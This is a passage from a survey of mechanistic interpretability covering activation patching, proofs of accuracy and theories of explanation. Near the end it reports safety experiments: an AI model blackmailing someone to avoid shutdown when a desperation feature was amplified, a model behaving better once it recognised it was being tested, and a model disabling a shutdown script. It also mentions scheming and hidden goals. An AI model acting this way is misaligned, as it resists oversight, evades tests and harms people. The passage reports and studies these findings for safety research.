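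Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that in the copying network, even the direction for h3 fails the removal test. Patching it from 5 into 1 gives 5, but only 1.8 once the part that the output weights ignore is removed. The test would therefore reject the one direction that everyone agrees is genuine. They add that the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer on only 4.2% of trials, which they read as a failure to find anything. They also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, for training each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only return the answer from the source prompt.

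The objection to the removal test is sound, and Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the copying network's labels depend on the choice of coordinates. But the objection does not affect the comparison with the whole MLP. If the layer as a whole passes on nothing that favours the other name, a direction inside it that does so is poor evidence about how the model normally runs. The low 4.2% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a part can contribute without being able to change the answer alone. Wu and colleagues found that single heads in layer 8 scored 0% on the same variable, although the heads together carried it.

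Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn the comparison with the whole into a general check. They prove that if we split an activation into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching the parts add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. If one part has an effect of 3 and the whole has an effect of 1, the other parts must contribute about −2, so the part's larger effect doesn't mean that it isolates the variable more cleanly.

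At 16,489 of 18,221 places tested in six small models, patching a trained direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation. In one film-review example, patching the whole activation at a verb in layer 10 moved the answer 9% as far as changing the whole input did, while patching only the trained direction moved it 86% as far. Most of the excess came from the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a direction for pushing the answer further. At the last state before the output, that objective produced median effects of 1.6 to 3 times the effect of changing the input, depending on the model. An objective that trained the direction to match the effect of changing the input missed it by a median of 3%.

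Much of the excess ran through attention, where the altered state could draw more attention from later positions than it normally does. Freezing the attention weights removed 58% of the excess, but whole-activation patches kept 90% of their effect. A whole-activation patch can still have a small effect because two signals cancel. That would matter for a claim about what the layer stores, but less for a claim about what it passes on, since later layers receive the net result.

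Measuring how unusual a patched activation is may not reveal such cases. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so switching them off showed which interventions relied on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, two standard distance measures ranked a success that relied on a planted pathway as more unusual than a genuine one only 21% to 46% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

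Liu and Chen did better by holding later neurons within the ranges seen in normal runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the decision disappeared. This method ranked the two kinds of success correctly 82% to 100% of the time when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was abnormal.

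In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of search on subject–verb agreement that excluded the most obvious directions. These mostly low figures don't contradict Tanyel and Ayvaz, who measured the size of an effect, not whether it relied on abnormal neurons. The neuron test may also miss changes in attention. Hidden pathways seem to be uncommon in ordinary patching, but a search that rewards large effects can select for them.

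### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Even a natural-looking change of a sensible size can do nothing on one prompt and a lot on another. In October 2026, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of an intervention into three factors. They measured a concept by the total probability of words that express it. For a small change v to an activation,

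change in the concept's probability ≈ SD(Jv) × SD(r) × correlation(r, Jv)

Here J converts the change in the activation into changes in every token's score, and r is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations (SD) and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

*Capacity* is SD(Jv), or how unevenly the intervention moves the scores. An intervention that raises every score by the same amount has zero capacity and leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Responsiveness* is SD(r), which equals √(P × (1 − P)) if the concept's words have a total probability of P. It is 0.5 when P is 50% and about 0.1 when P is 1% or 99%. *Alignment* is the correlation, which is positive if the intervention favours the concept's words over the others.

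Suppose the model gives "green" a probability of 20%, "blue" 50% and "red" 30%. An intervention that raises the score of "green" by a small amount has a capacity of 0.4 per point, a responsiveness of 0.4 and an alignment of 1, so the probability of "green" rises at a rate of 0.16 per point. If the intervention raises the score of "blue" instead, the capacity is 0.5 and the alignment is −0.5, so the probability of "green" falls at a rate of 0.10 per point. If "green" had started at 1%, raising its score would have increased its probability at a rate of only 0.01 per point.

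The formula is a mathematical identity for very small changes, so Shafran and Geva tested whether it is also useful for larger ones. They used four model families, 50 concepts and 16,000 passages of web text. For each concept, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on neutral text from the average on text that expressed the concept. They added that direction at one of the last eight positions, then compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each of three factors: capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Compared with cases where all three were high, the effect was 84% smaller when only capacity was low and 95% smaller when only responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, the intervention could make the concept less likely.

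The two percentages depend on how widely each factor varied in this text, so they don't show that responsiveness matters more than capacity in general. But they do show how easily a researcher could get a null result from the wrong prompt. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens already in the model's top 2.5%.

The best direction varies because J depends on the context. Other words in the prompt change where heads attend and which neurons are active, so later layers turn the same small push into different changes in the scores. The prompt also determines which words compete with the concept. When Shafran and Geva calculated the best direction separately for each context, directions for the same concept were nearly at right angles in early layers. They were more similar in later layers, but a direction from another context still had at most 40%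 of the local direction's alignment.

The effect of an intervention also depends on its position. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the last position had the highest capacity, but its alignment with the direction for green was only 0.14. At the earlier word "green", the alignment was 0.88, and intervening there had an estimated effect on the probability that the next word is "green" 3.2 times as large as intervening at the last position.

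A feature's downstream connections partly predict whether intervening on it will change the model's behaviour, according to *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, a preliminary note from May 2026 by the Anthropic researchers Goel, Kauvar and Turner. The note describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and promote similar words. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the second did not. The second feature's strongest connections led to features for hexadecimal colour codes. When they asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

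They then made ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which affected a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 is perfect, and random ranking would average 0.5. When Claude was given text that activates each feature, the right feature's average rank was 0.457. Adding the words each feature promotes improved this only to 0.446, adding each feature's downstream connections instead improved it to 0.381, and adding both improved it to 0.355. The connections help, but with so few groups and scores this far from 0, they are no substitute for running the intervention.

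### Averages and the choice of interventions

Most published scores average over many interventions, and an average can hide differences in their effects. In the film-review example, one training run produced a direction that strongly moved the answer when the source review was negative, but on the other half of the pairs it moved the answer only 3% as far as changing the input did.

The rule for sampling interventions is also part of the claim. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, the digit networks' scores fell sharply when more units were swapped. With 256 units, the 10% rule swaps about 26 at a time, which tests whether the simplified network handles small departures from a normal run. The 50% rule swaps about 128, which tests it on mixtures of two images that may resemble neither.

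Changing the swap rate can change which explanation looks best. Among versions with 128 units, one that merged similar units matched the original network 95.6% of the time at a 10% swap rate, compared with 91.7% for one that kept the most variable units. At a 50% swap rate, their scores were 48.3% and 49.3%, too close to tell apart. The choice of agreement measure also mattered more at the higher rate. Comparing final answers or whole probability distributions made no detectable difference at swap rates up to 20%, but at 50% one test gave 67% agreement for answers and 58% for distributions.

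Researchers often run more tests where they expect failures, which would bias a simple average. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* corrects for this by weighting the results. If researchers try a risky kind of swap three times as often as the stated rule would, each result from it counts a third as much. They can then focus on likely failures without changing the claim, but even a narrow confidence interval applies only to the inputs and interventions they stated.

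### Matching the regime to the claim

To find out what a model does on a given set of prompts, researchers should keep its activations close to those it normally produces. They should insert values from real runs on those prompts, go no further than fully replacing one value with another, and compare the effect of changing any trained direction with the effect of changing the whole activation that contains it. Total effects show what the answer depends on, and direct effects help show how a part contributes. If ablating a part seems to do nothing, researchers should test other parts likely to compensate for it and look at individual prompts before concluding that the model doesn't use it.

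Claims about what a model could be made to do allow a much wider range of interventions. Goel and colleagues amplified a feature related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, in a test scenario where the model faces shutdown and could blackmail someone to prevent it. Haiku normally recognises the test and refuses, but with the feature amplified it blackmailed. One success shows that the model can produce this behaviour under that intervention, however unnatural the feature's value. It doesn't show that desperation drives the model's ordinary choices. A failure would have shown little, because a different amplification strength, prompt or direction might have worked.

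Claims about what the model would do in other contexts are the hardest to support. A direction that controls a concept on one kind of text may align poorly with that concept on another, and a compensating component may affect the output only after someone has edited the model. Tests of such a claim therefore have to sample prompts and interventions from the conditions it covers, or from conditions in which researchers have reason to think the model works the same way.

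## Prediction and proof as measures of understanding

A causal description that passes every swap test on one kind of prompt lets a researcher control the model on those prompts. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this usually isn't enough for a good explanation, because people also care about untried inputs and the effects of further training. They add that most tasks are open-ended. "Summarising text" covers far more than any list of test prompts, and nobody has defined its exact limits.

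Their example is a child who learns the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces. If the child judges whether each pair matches and then compares the two judgements, the child should be able to do the same with arrows pointing up and down. If the child can tell the arrows apart but still fails, the internal state that seemed to represent "these two are the same" represented at most sameness among shapes and faces.

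The original causal claim can still be true after such a failure. The child may well have used that method for shapes and faces, so the failure only narrows the context the claim covers. An explanation of an *ability* must therefore generalise, but a description of what a model does on a fixed set of inputs can be correct without generalising.

### Predicting when a model will be right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether causal variables found on familiar prompts help predict which unfamiliar prompts a model will get right. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

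In one task, PriceTag, the model has to judge whether an item's price lies between two limits, for example, whether $7 is between $5 and $10. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the price is above the lower limit and another for whether it is below the upper limit. The team located both variables with distributed alignment search, using ordinary prompts. They then changed the currency symbol, which doesn't affect the comparison, and the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. The team checked whether the two variables could be used to identify the model's mistakes.

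Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, has four steps:

1. Collect ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Run the model on the new prompt and record the activations that hold one of the causal variables.
3. Insert those activations into runs on several of the ordinary prompts, leaving the rest of each run alone.
4. Count how often the output is the one that the algorithm predicts.

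Suppose the new prompt asks whether a 7 lira item costs between 5 and 10 lira, so the price is above the lower limit. An ordinary prompt asks whether a $3 item costs between $5 and $10, and the answer is no. Inserting "above the lower limit" from the new prompt should change that answer to yes. If swaps like this succeed, the model has probably processed the price in lira as it processes prices in dollars, and its answer to the new prompt is more likely to be right.

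The other method, *value probing*, needs no swaps once the variable has been located. The team trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value, such as true or false, from the activations that hold it. The score for a new prompt is the classifier's confidence in the most likely value. A low score suggests that the activations don't clearly encode any one value.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two kinds of baseline. A *confidence score* is based on the probability the model assigns to its own answer. A *correctness probe* is a linear classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers, usually using activations at the last token of the prompt. They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (the AUC-ROC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

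The other tasks were the two-names task, naming a city's country, multiple-choice exam questions, and an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. The team altered each task in two ways. These are some of the results, with the best of four versions of the confidence score:

| Test | Confidence score | Correctness probe (last token) | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
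| Prices, ordinary prompts | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| Prices, different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Two names, ordinary prompts | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.804 | 0.999 |
| Two names, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Exam questions, ordinary prompts | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.785 |
| Exam questions, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, ordinary prompts | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.774 | 0.919 |
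| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten tests on the altered prompts, although the causal methods had no consistent advantage on ordinary prompts. The correctness probe scored highest of these four methods on ordinary price questions, but did no better than the confidence score when the currency changed. It had apparently learned to use features that correlate with right answers only in dollar prompts.

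The result for the changed currency also depended on how the team scored the swaps. The 0.856 comes from a version that extracts the yes or no from the model's reply. A more general version, which scores the first words of the reply, reached only 0.624, no better than the confidence score. Knowing the causal variable was therefore not enough in this case, because the team also had to know what counted as an answer.

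### What a good forecast establishes

A black-box predictor can forecast a model's mistakes without identifying anything that causes them, just as a barometer predicts storms but holding its needle still doesn't prevent them. Huang and colleagues compared confidence scores with counterfactual simulation as predictors of such mistakes when they asked a model to name a city's country. After two examples from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and the best confidence score reached 0.933, compared with 0.932 for counterfactual simulation. With examples from Suriname, accuracy was 72%, and the confidence score was 0.739, compared with 0.931 for counterfactual simulation.

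The Vietnamese result alone gives no reason to prefer the causal account. The Surinamese result favours it, because the causal variable remained informative when the model's confidence didn't. A black-box predictor trained on more varied prompts might still match the score of 0.931. But it couldn't be used to work out what would happen if an internal variable changed, so good prediction can support a causal explanation but can't replace one.

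A correct causal claim can also be a poor basis for prediction. On ordinary prompts, variables with higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally better predicted whether the model's answer would be correct, but this stopped being true as IIA approached 1. Some variables in early layers strongly affected the answer but only weakly predicted whether it would be right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily even when it goes on to make a mistake. They propose using predictive success to choose between two candidate locations with similar IIA, which seems reasonable.

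These experiments cover only part of what Geiger, Harding and Icard want from an explanation. Counterfactual simulation requires running the model on the new prompt first, so it detects likely mistakes after they happen. It also estimates only whether an answer is right, not what the answer will be. A short program could check the answers about prices and names, so these tasks are useful for testing the causal variables but have little practical value. On the exam questions, where checking is harder, the advantage over the confidence score was only 0.04 with the misleading option. The weights also stayed fixed, so the results don't show whether a causal description would help predict the effects of further training.

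### Turning an explanation into a proof

A proof covers every input in a stated set, so it accounts for rare failures that tests on a sample of new prompts can miss. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, since a good explanation should give a high bound and a short proof.

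Each transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer with one attention head and no MLP. The team trained 151 of them from different random starting points, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million, and count the right answers. The result is exact, but the method requires no understanding of the network, because it works on any network whose inputs we can list. A shorter proof needs a reason why some cases don't have to be checked.

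According to the explanation, the attention head attends mostly to the largest number, with attention rising about 3.4-fold each time a number increases by 1, and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers has little effect. Because the head takes a weighted average, the team could prove that right answers on certain simple sequences guarantee right answers on more varied ones. To cover 10, 50, 30, 20, for example, the team only needed to check sequences that end in 20, have 50 as their largest number, and contain at most one of 10 and 30. The sequences checked in this proof have at most three different numbers each, so the number of checks grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power.

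| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid going through all sets of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without combining related parts first | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two proofs are about equally long, but one gives a much better bound. The difference comes from knowing which parts of the network depend on the same number. As a simplified example, suppose one part adds 10 points to the right answer when a number is even and subtracts 10 when it is odd, while another part does the opposite. Together they always contribute 0. If we find the worst case for each part separately, we have to allow for −20, although that can never happen. If we know that both parts depend on the same number, we can add them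 before finding the worst case, which is then 0. Otherwise, we could rule out −20 only by checking the combinations one by one, so the same bound would need a longer proof.

The team wrote 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variations on the shortest kind. Better bounds generally required more calculation. Among proofs of the same kind, the bounds tended to be higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely, meaning that their attention depended almost entirely on the size of each number. The parts of the proof that the team couldn't shorten seemed to be those they understood least, such as the part about how the head copies a number.

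These proofs are stricter than circuit tests that use mean or resampling ablation. For the unexplained parts of the network, researchers have to assume the most damaging values they can't rule out. If the model's answer on an input could be wrong under that assumption, it counts as wrong, so a lower bound of 70% on accuracy doesn't mean that the explanation fails on 30% of inputs.

### Choosing between rival explanations

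A proof can also expose a gap that interventions miss. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied 100 small networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Earlier work had produced two different explanations of how such networks find the answer.

Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation, in which the network treats every pair in essentially the same way. An idealised network that follows this explanation exactly needs only one test run, because the result holds for the other pairs by symmetry. The remaining step is to bound how far the real network can differ from the ideal one. If the ideal network scores the right answer 5 points above any other, and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right.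 If they could reduce it by 6, the proof doesn't show whether the real network is right on that input.

This method averaged 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and little or nothing for most of the others. When the team inspected the failures, they found that many of those networks actually worked differently from the explanation.

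They also built a proof from one of the earlier explanations, which holds that each neuron responds alike to certain groups of rearrangements. The proof gave no useful bound for any network. Causal interventions had been consistent with this explanation but did not strongly support it, because Wu and colleagues found effects in the same direction when they repeated the interventions on a network that couldn't work in the proposed way. The proof was the more demanding test of this explanation. They caution, however, that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the person translating the explanation into a proof may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

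### Proofs for larger networks

The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied had no MLPs, which are harder to summarise because of their non-linear functions. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to an MLP in a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier researchers had described this MLP's inputs and outputs, but had confirmed their description by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one rectangle. They could then bound its error using the weights alone, with computation proportional to the number of weights.

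People still had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to produce them automatically from a *crosscoder*, a learned dictionary of features that covers many layers at once. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave useful bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. This failure helped to locate one source of error that the features left unexplained. Several features can act on the same neuron, where their effects don't simply add up. The researchers then trained crosscoders to reduce this overlap. In a middle layer of the model, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

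In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied formal verification to sparse autoencoders and transcoders for GPT-2 and other small language models. They proved an upper limit on the difference between each replacement and the part of the model it replaces, over a range of activations that covers rewordings of a sentence. In GPT-2, this limit was much higher in later layers. Loose limits can't fully explain the increase, because the largest differences they actually found also grew.

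Retraining one autoencoder reduced the proved limit by about 90%. But only two or three of the original sentence's 20 strongest features were guaranteed to remain among the strongest after rewording. The autoencoder may not be the cause, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's own next-token prediction 21% of the time. Ladner and Althoff also had to define the range of activations separately for each layer, because current methods can't track that range through a whole language model.

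### When small errors ruin a proof

An explanation can be broadly right and still give a useless bound. Suppose a network has 100 small unexplained effects, each of which randomly raises or lowers the right answer's lead by 1 point. If the explained part of the network provides a lead of 50, the network will be wrong on fewer than one input in a million. But unless a proof can rule out all the effects lowering the lead at once, it has to allow for a loss of 100, so it can't guarantee the right answer on any input.

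Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a one-layer network. The head's attention depends on a product of several matrices, and a simple approximation to that product had only a small error. When they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the total error was orders of magnitude larger and the bound became trivial. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, requiring a short proof would rule out many explanations that correctly identify the main causes of a behaviour.

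The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, now aims for good estimates instead of guaranteed bounds. Estimates raise the black-box objection again, because anyone can estimate a network's accuracy by running it on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* therefore requires the estimate to follow from the network's structure. If an alarm sounds only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, we can calculate that it sounds once in 10¹⁸ cases. Finding this out by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. By ARC's standard, a structural estimate should be at least as accurate as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation.

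ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks released in January 2026, shows how hard this standard is to meet. Some of the networks find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC used the weights of one with 10 parameters to estimate its error rate at about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC says it more or less fully understands another with 32 parameters.

The next network ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and is 95.3% accurate. The researchers worked out what several of its neurons approximately compute, including one that tracks the largest number up to the step before last. They used these ideas to build by hand a larger network that is 99% accurate. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own design, and they had no good way to account for the errors in their approximations. So although their descriptions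 of individual neurons may well be right, they couldn't estimate the trained network's accuracy from its structure as well as they could by sampling.

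## Whether understanding requires more or less than causal structure

Suppose researchers have a complete and correct causal graph of one behaviour, such as a chat model's refusal of harmful requests. The graph has a million nodes and correctly predicts the effect of every intervention on them, and nobody has found a smaller one that does as well. Reading it at one minute per node, eight hours a day, would take almost six years.

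A graph of that size is plausible. The largest Gemma 3 model needs hundreds of thousands of neurons for a single token, so a full account of even a short reply could exceed a million nodes.

The graph is still far simpler than the billions of weights in a large model, and it responds to interventions as the model does, so the researchers understand the refusals by the causal standard. Many people would say they don't, because nobody can follow the explanation. Others wouldn't care whether it counts as understanding until they knew what anyone could do with the graph.

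### Four requirements for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the kind of explanation it seeks. Such an explanation has four properties:

- *Model-level*: it explains the neural network itself, which turns a text into probabilities for the next token. A chatbot is a larger system that also has a rule for picking tokens, and perhaps search tools or other models. Explaining a chatbot's answer by reading its written reasoning is a system-level explanation.
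- *Ontic*: it refers to things that exist in the network. An *epistemic* explanation, by contrast, may use convenient fictions to help someone predict what the network will do.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: it gives the steps from input to output without gaps. A correlation (ice cream sales rise with temperature), a purpose (the heart is for pumping blood) or a general law is not enough.
- *Falsifiable*: some possible result would show that it is wrong.

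The million-node graph has all four properties, so it is a valid mechanistic explanation. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept the view that someone understands a phenomenon when they *grasp* an accurate explanation of it, and a person can have the graph on a hard drive without grasping it. They connect understanding with compression, since a good explanation uses regularities to convey a lot briefly. They don't think brevity is enough, though, because a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand.

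Published explanations meet the third requirement, "without gaps", less well than the imaginary graph does. Wang and colleagues' account of the two-names task leaves out what the MLPs do, and attribution graphs contain error terms of unknown origin. Read strictly, the requirement would exclude most of the field's best-known results, so it works better as a goal than as a minimum standard.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily* faithful, over some set of inputs, to the extent that the values it gives for each layer match the model's activations there. They call the ideal target the model's *ur-explanation*, an account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it learned.

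This definition needs a restricted alignment map and a causal requirement. An explanation with only two variables gives no values for each layer without a map, and a flexible enough map can make almost any algorithm match. The causal requirement is needed because matching activations on ordinary inputs doesn't establish what causes what. In the film-review network described earlier, one number records favourable wording and the other records an exclamation mark. If every favourable review in the dataset had an exclamation mark and no other review did, the two numbers would always be equal. An explanation that based the label on the exclamation mark would then match every activation and every output, but it would still be wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a better version, which requires the explanation to have the model's causal structure at every stage and has to be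 checked with interventions.

Proponents of the causal standard concede that it has limits. The right amount of detail depends on the purpose, since roughly steering a model requires less detail than guaranteeing its safety. Researchers' assumptions also shape what they find. Those who use sparse autoencoders, for example, have already assumed that features are linear and rarely active. Detailed explanations may not combine into higher-level ones, and an account of one network may not explain a system in which several models and tools interact.

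A more basic worry is that a model's behaviour may depend on *alien concepts*, which no human could ever grasp. The field depends on there being few of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this assumption as a conjecture, the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligences, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as memory aids. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for either form, and they say that convincing evidence against the weak one should make researchers reconsider the whole project.

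The million-node graph could be hard to understand because its nodes stand for alien concepts, in which case no summary would help much. Or each node might have a plain meaning, such as "the request mentions a weapon", and the graph would be hard to understand only because it has so many nodes. Tigges and colleagues could often predict a neuron's strong activations from a short description, which suggests that the number of nodes may be the larger obstacle in current models.

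### Intelligibility and idealisation

Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, calls a theory *intelligible* to scientists if its qualities make it easy for them to use. One sign is that they can see roughly what follows from it without calculating. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as fast-moving particles can see that squeezing it into half the space will make the particles hit the walls more often, so the pressure will rise.

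The network that compares two pairs of objects is intelligible in this sense. Anyone who knows the algorithm can say what will happen if we swap in the result for a pair that matches. No person could work this out from the million-node graph. A computer could, but it could also do so from the weights. Intelligibility therefore gives us a reason to prefer a shorter description, and the interventionist account does not provide one.

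Requiring intelligibility also makes understanding relative to people. A graph that baffles a newcomer may be intelligible to an expert with good software, so whether "we understand this behaviour" is true depends partly on who "we" are. An explanation can be intelligible and still false, as the first hypothesis about the parentheses model was, so intelligibility can only be required in addition to the causal test.

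An *idealisation* is a deliberate falsehood that makes a description easier to use. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. Both assumptions are false, but the law is accurate to well within 1% for air at everyday pressures. On Strevens's account, an idealisation helps by showing that the factors it ignores make no difference, which a full molecular description would obscure.

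An idealisation involves a false claim, whereas an explanation that only leaves out detail can still be true. "The bird pecked because the target was red" is true even though it omits the exact shade. "The model chooses a name using only the names and their order" is false of GPT-2 small, because the object in the sentence sometimes affects the answer. This is a good idealisation for explaining how the model usually finds the right name, but a bad one for explaining its errors, some of which depend on the object.

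Ayonrinde and Jaburi class explanations that rely on such fictions as epistemic, so their ontic requirement seems to rule them out. By contrast, Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that simplified stand-ins for opaque AI systems can help people understand those systems even though they misrepresent them, as many scientific models misrepresent their subjects. Physicists know why the size of gas molecules hardly matters at low pressure and when it begins to matter, but interpretability researchers usually have to run interventions to learn the same about the factors they ignore. A reasonable compromise is to allow an idealisation when such interventions show that the omitted factors make little difference to the behaviour in question.

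In *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that explaining the pieces of an AI system separately doesn't show how it works as a whole, and that safety requires knowing this. They want researchers to look for the system's *functional organisation*, meaning what its parts do and how they work together, which a list of causes can also leave out. To find it, they recommend the coordinated strategies that life scientists use to study organisms.

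The million-node graph contains the model's functional organisation but doesn't show it. For example, 40,000 of the nodes might together detect that a request is harmful, and 3,000 others might turn that signal into a refusal. The graph includes all 43,000 without marking either group. Once someone finds the groups, they can treat each as a single variable and test this simpler description by swapping in values from other inputs. Functional organisation is therefore a coarser description of causal structure. Requiring that a person be able to use the description does go beyond causal structure.

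### Judging interpretability by results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer aims for complete causal accounts. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that they start from a practical goal that matters for the safety of future AI and measure progress on a *proxy task*, a related problem they can test on current models. They try simple methods first, including ones that don't examine the model's internals.

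Near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach to the team, who think the field's useful results have come from very incomplete understanding. They also found it easy to fool themselves. For much of 2024 they worked on sparse autoencoders and judged them mostly by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activations using few features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a given reconstruction error meant for understanding a model.

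The team learned more from practical tests, which mostly contradicted their prediction that classifiers built on autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar kinds of data. Autoencoders were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signals for whether a model knows facts about a particular person or place. But the team gave them lower priority, concluding that researchers who already know what they are looking for do better to build a dataset for studying it.

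Their leading example comes from Anthropic. In alignment tests before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, largely because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Autoencoder features did no better than this simple method.

The researchers needed the causal claim that changing this direction changes how the model behaves in tests, but they didn't need a full causal graph. Nanda and colleagues treat the 8% as misalignment that the tests missed. That is plausible, but subtracting the direction may have changed the model in other ways, so the 8% doesn't directly measure how often a model would misbehave if it didn't detect that it was being tested.

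In another case the team studied the model's behaviour and written reasoning without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been told that the machine would shut down if it asked for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow. When the team added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

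This intervention on the prompt is good evidence against a fixed determination to avoid shutdown, at least in this setting. It is weaker evidence that the model was confused, because a model that understood the request but gave the maths more weight would also comply once told which instruction came first. The difference hardly matters for wording the instructions, but it would matter for predicting what the model will do when nobody has stated a priority.

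The team would judge the million-node graph by what it allowed people to do. A computer might search it for every path by which a suspected test affects a refusal, which would be valuable even if no human read the rest. If a simple direction gave the same control, the graph would have added little. This standard concerns usefulness and leaves open whether anyone understands the refusals. When a project does aim at understanding, Nanda and colleagues recommend testing a falsifiable prediction derived from the explanation. They also describe an exercise in which one group trains a hidden goal into a model and another tries to find it.

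They acknowledge that a proxy task can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a written "I should lie now", would do well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

### The case for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Its author, who worked on the weight-sparse models, compares working without and with that understanding to two ways of fixing software. Print statements give a programmer a few clues per run, while a debugger can show at once that several assumptions were wrong. Looking inside a model matters most when rival explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they may if the model is scheming (hiding its real aims).

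The author also expects very advanced AI to differ a lot from current models. People who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working. One commenter adds that if developers detect a bad signal and train the model to remove it, the model may learn to hide the signal. Finding the underlying fault might let developers correct that instead.

The evidence for these arguments about what understanding would make possible is limited. Huang and colleagues showed that causal variables can help predict a model's mistakes on unfamiliar prompts, which supports part of the claim. But they tested each variable in the model where they found it, and the author's argument depends on knowledge that carries over to later and very different models.

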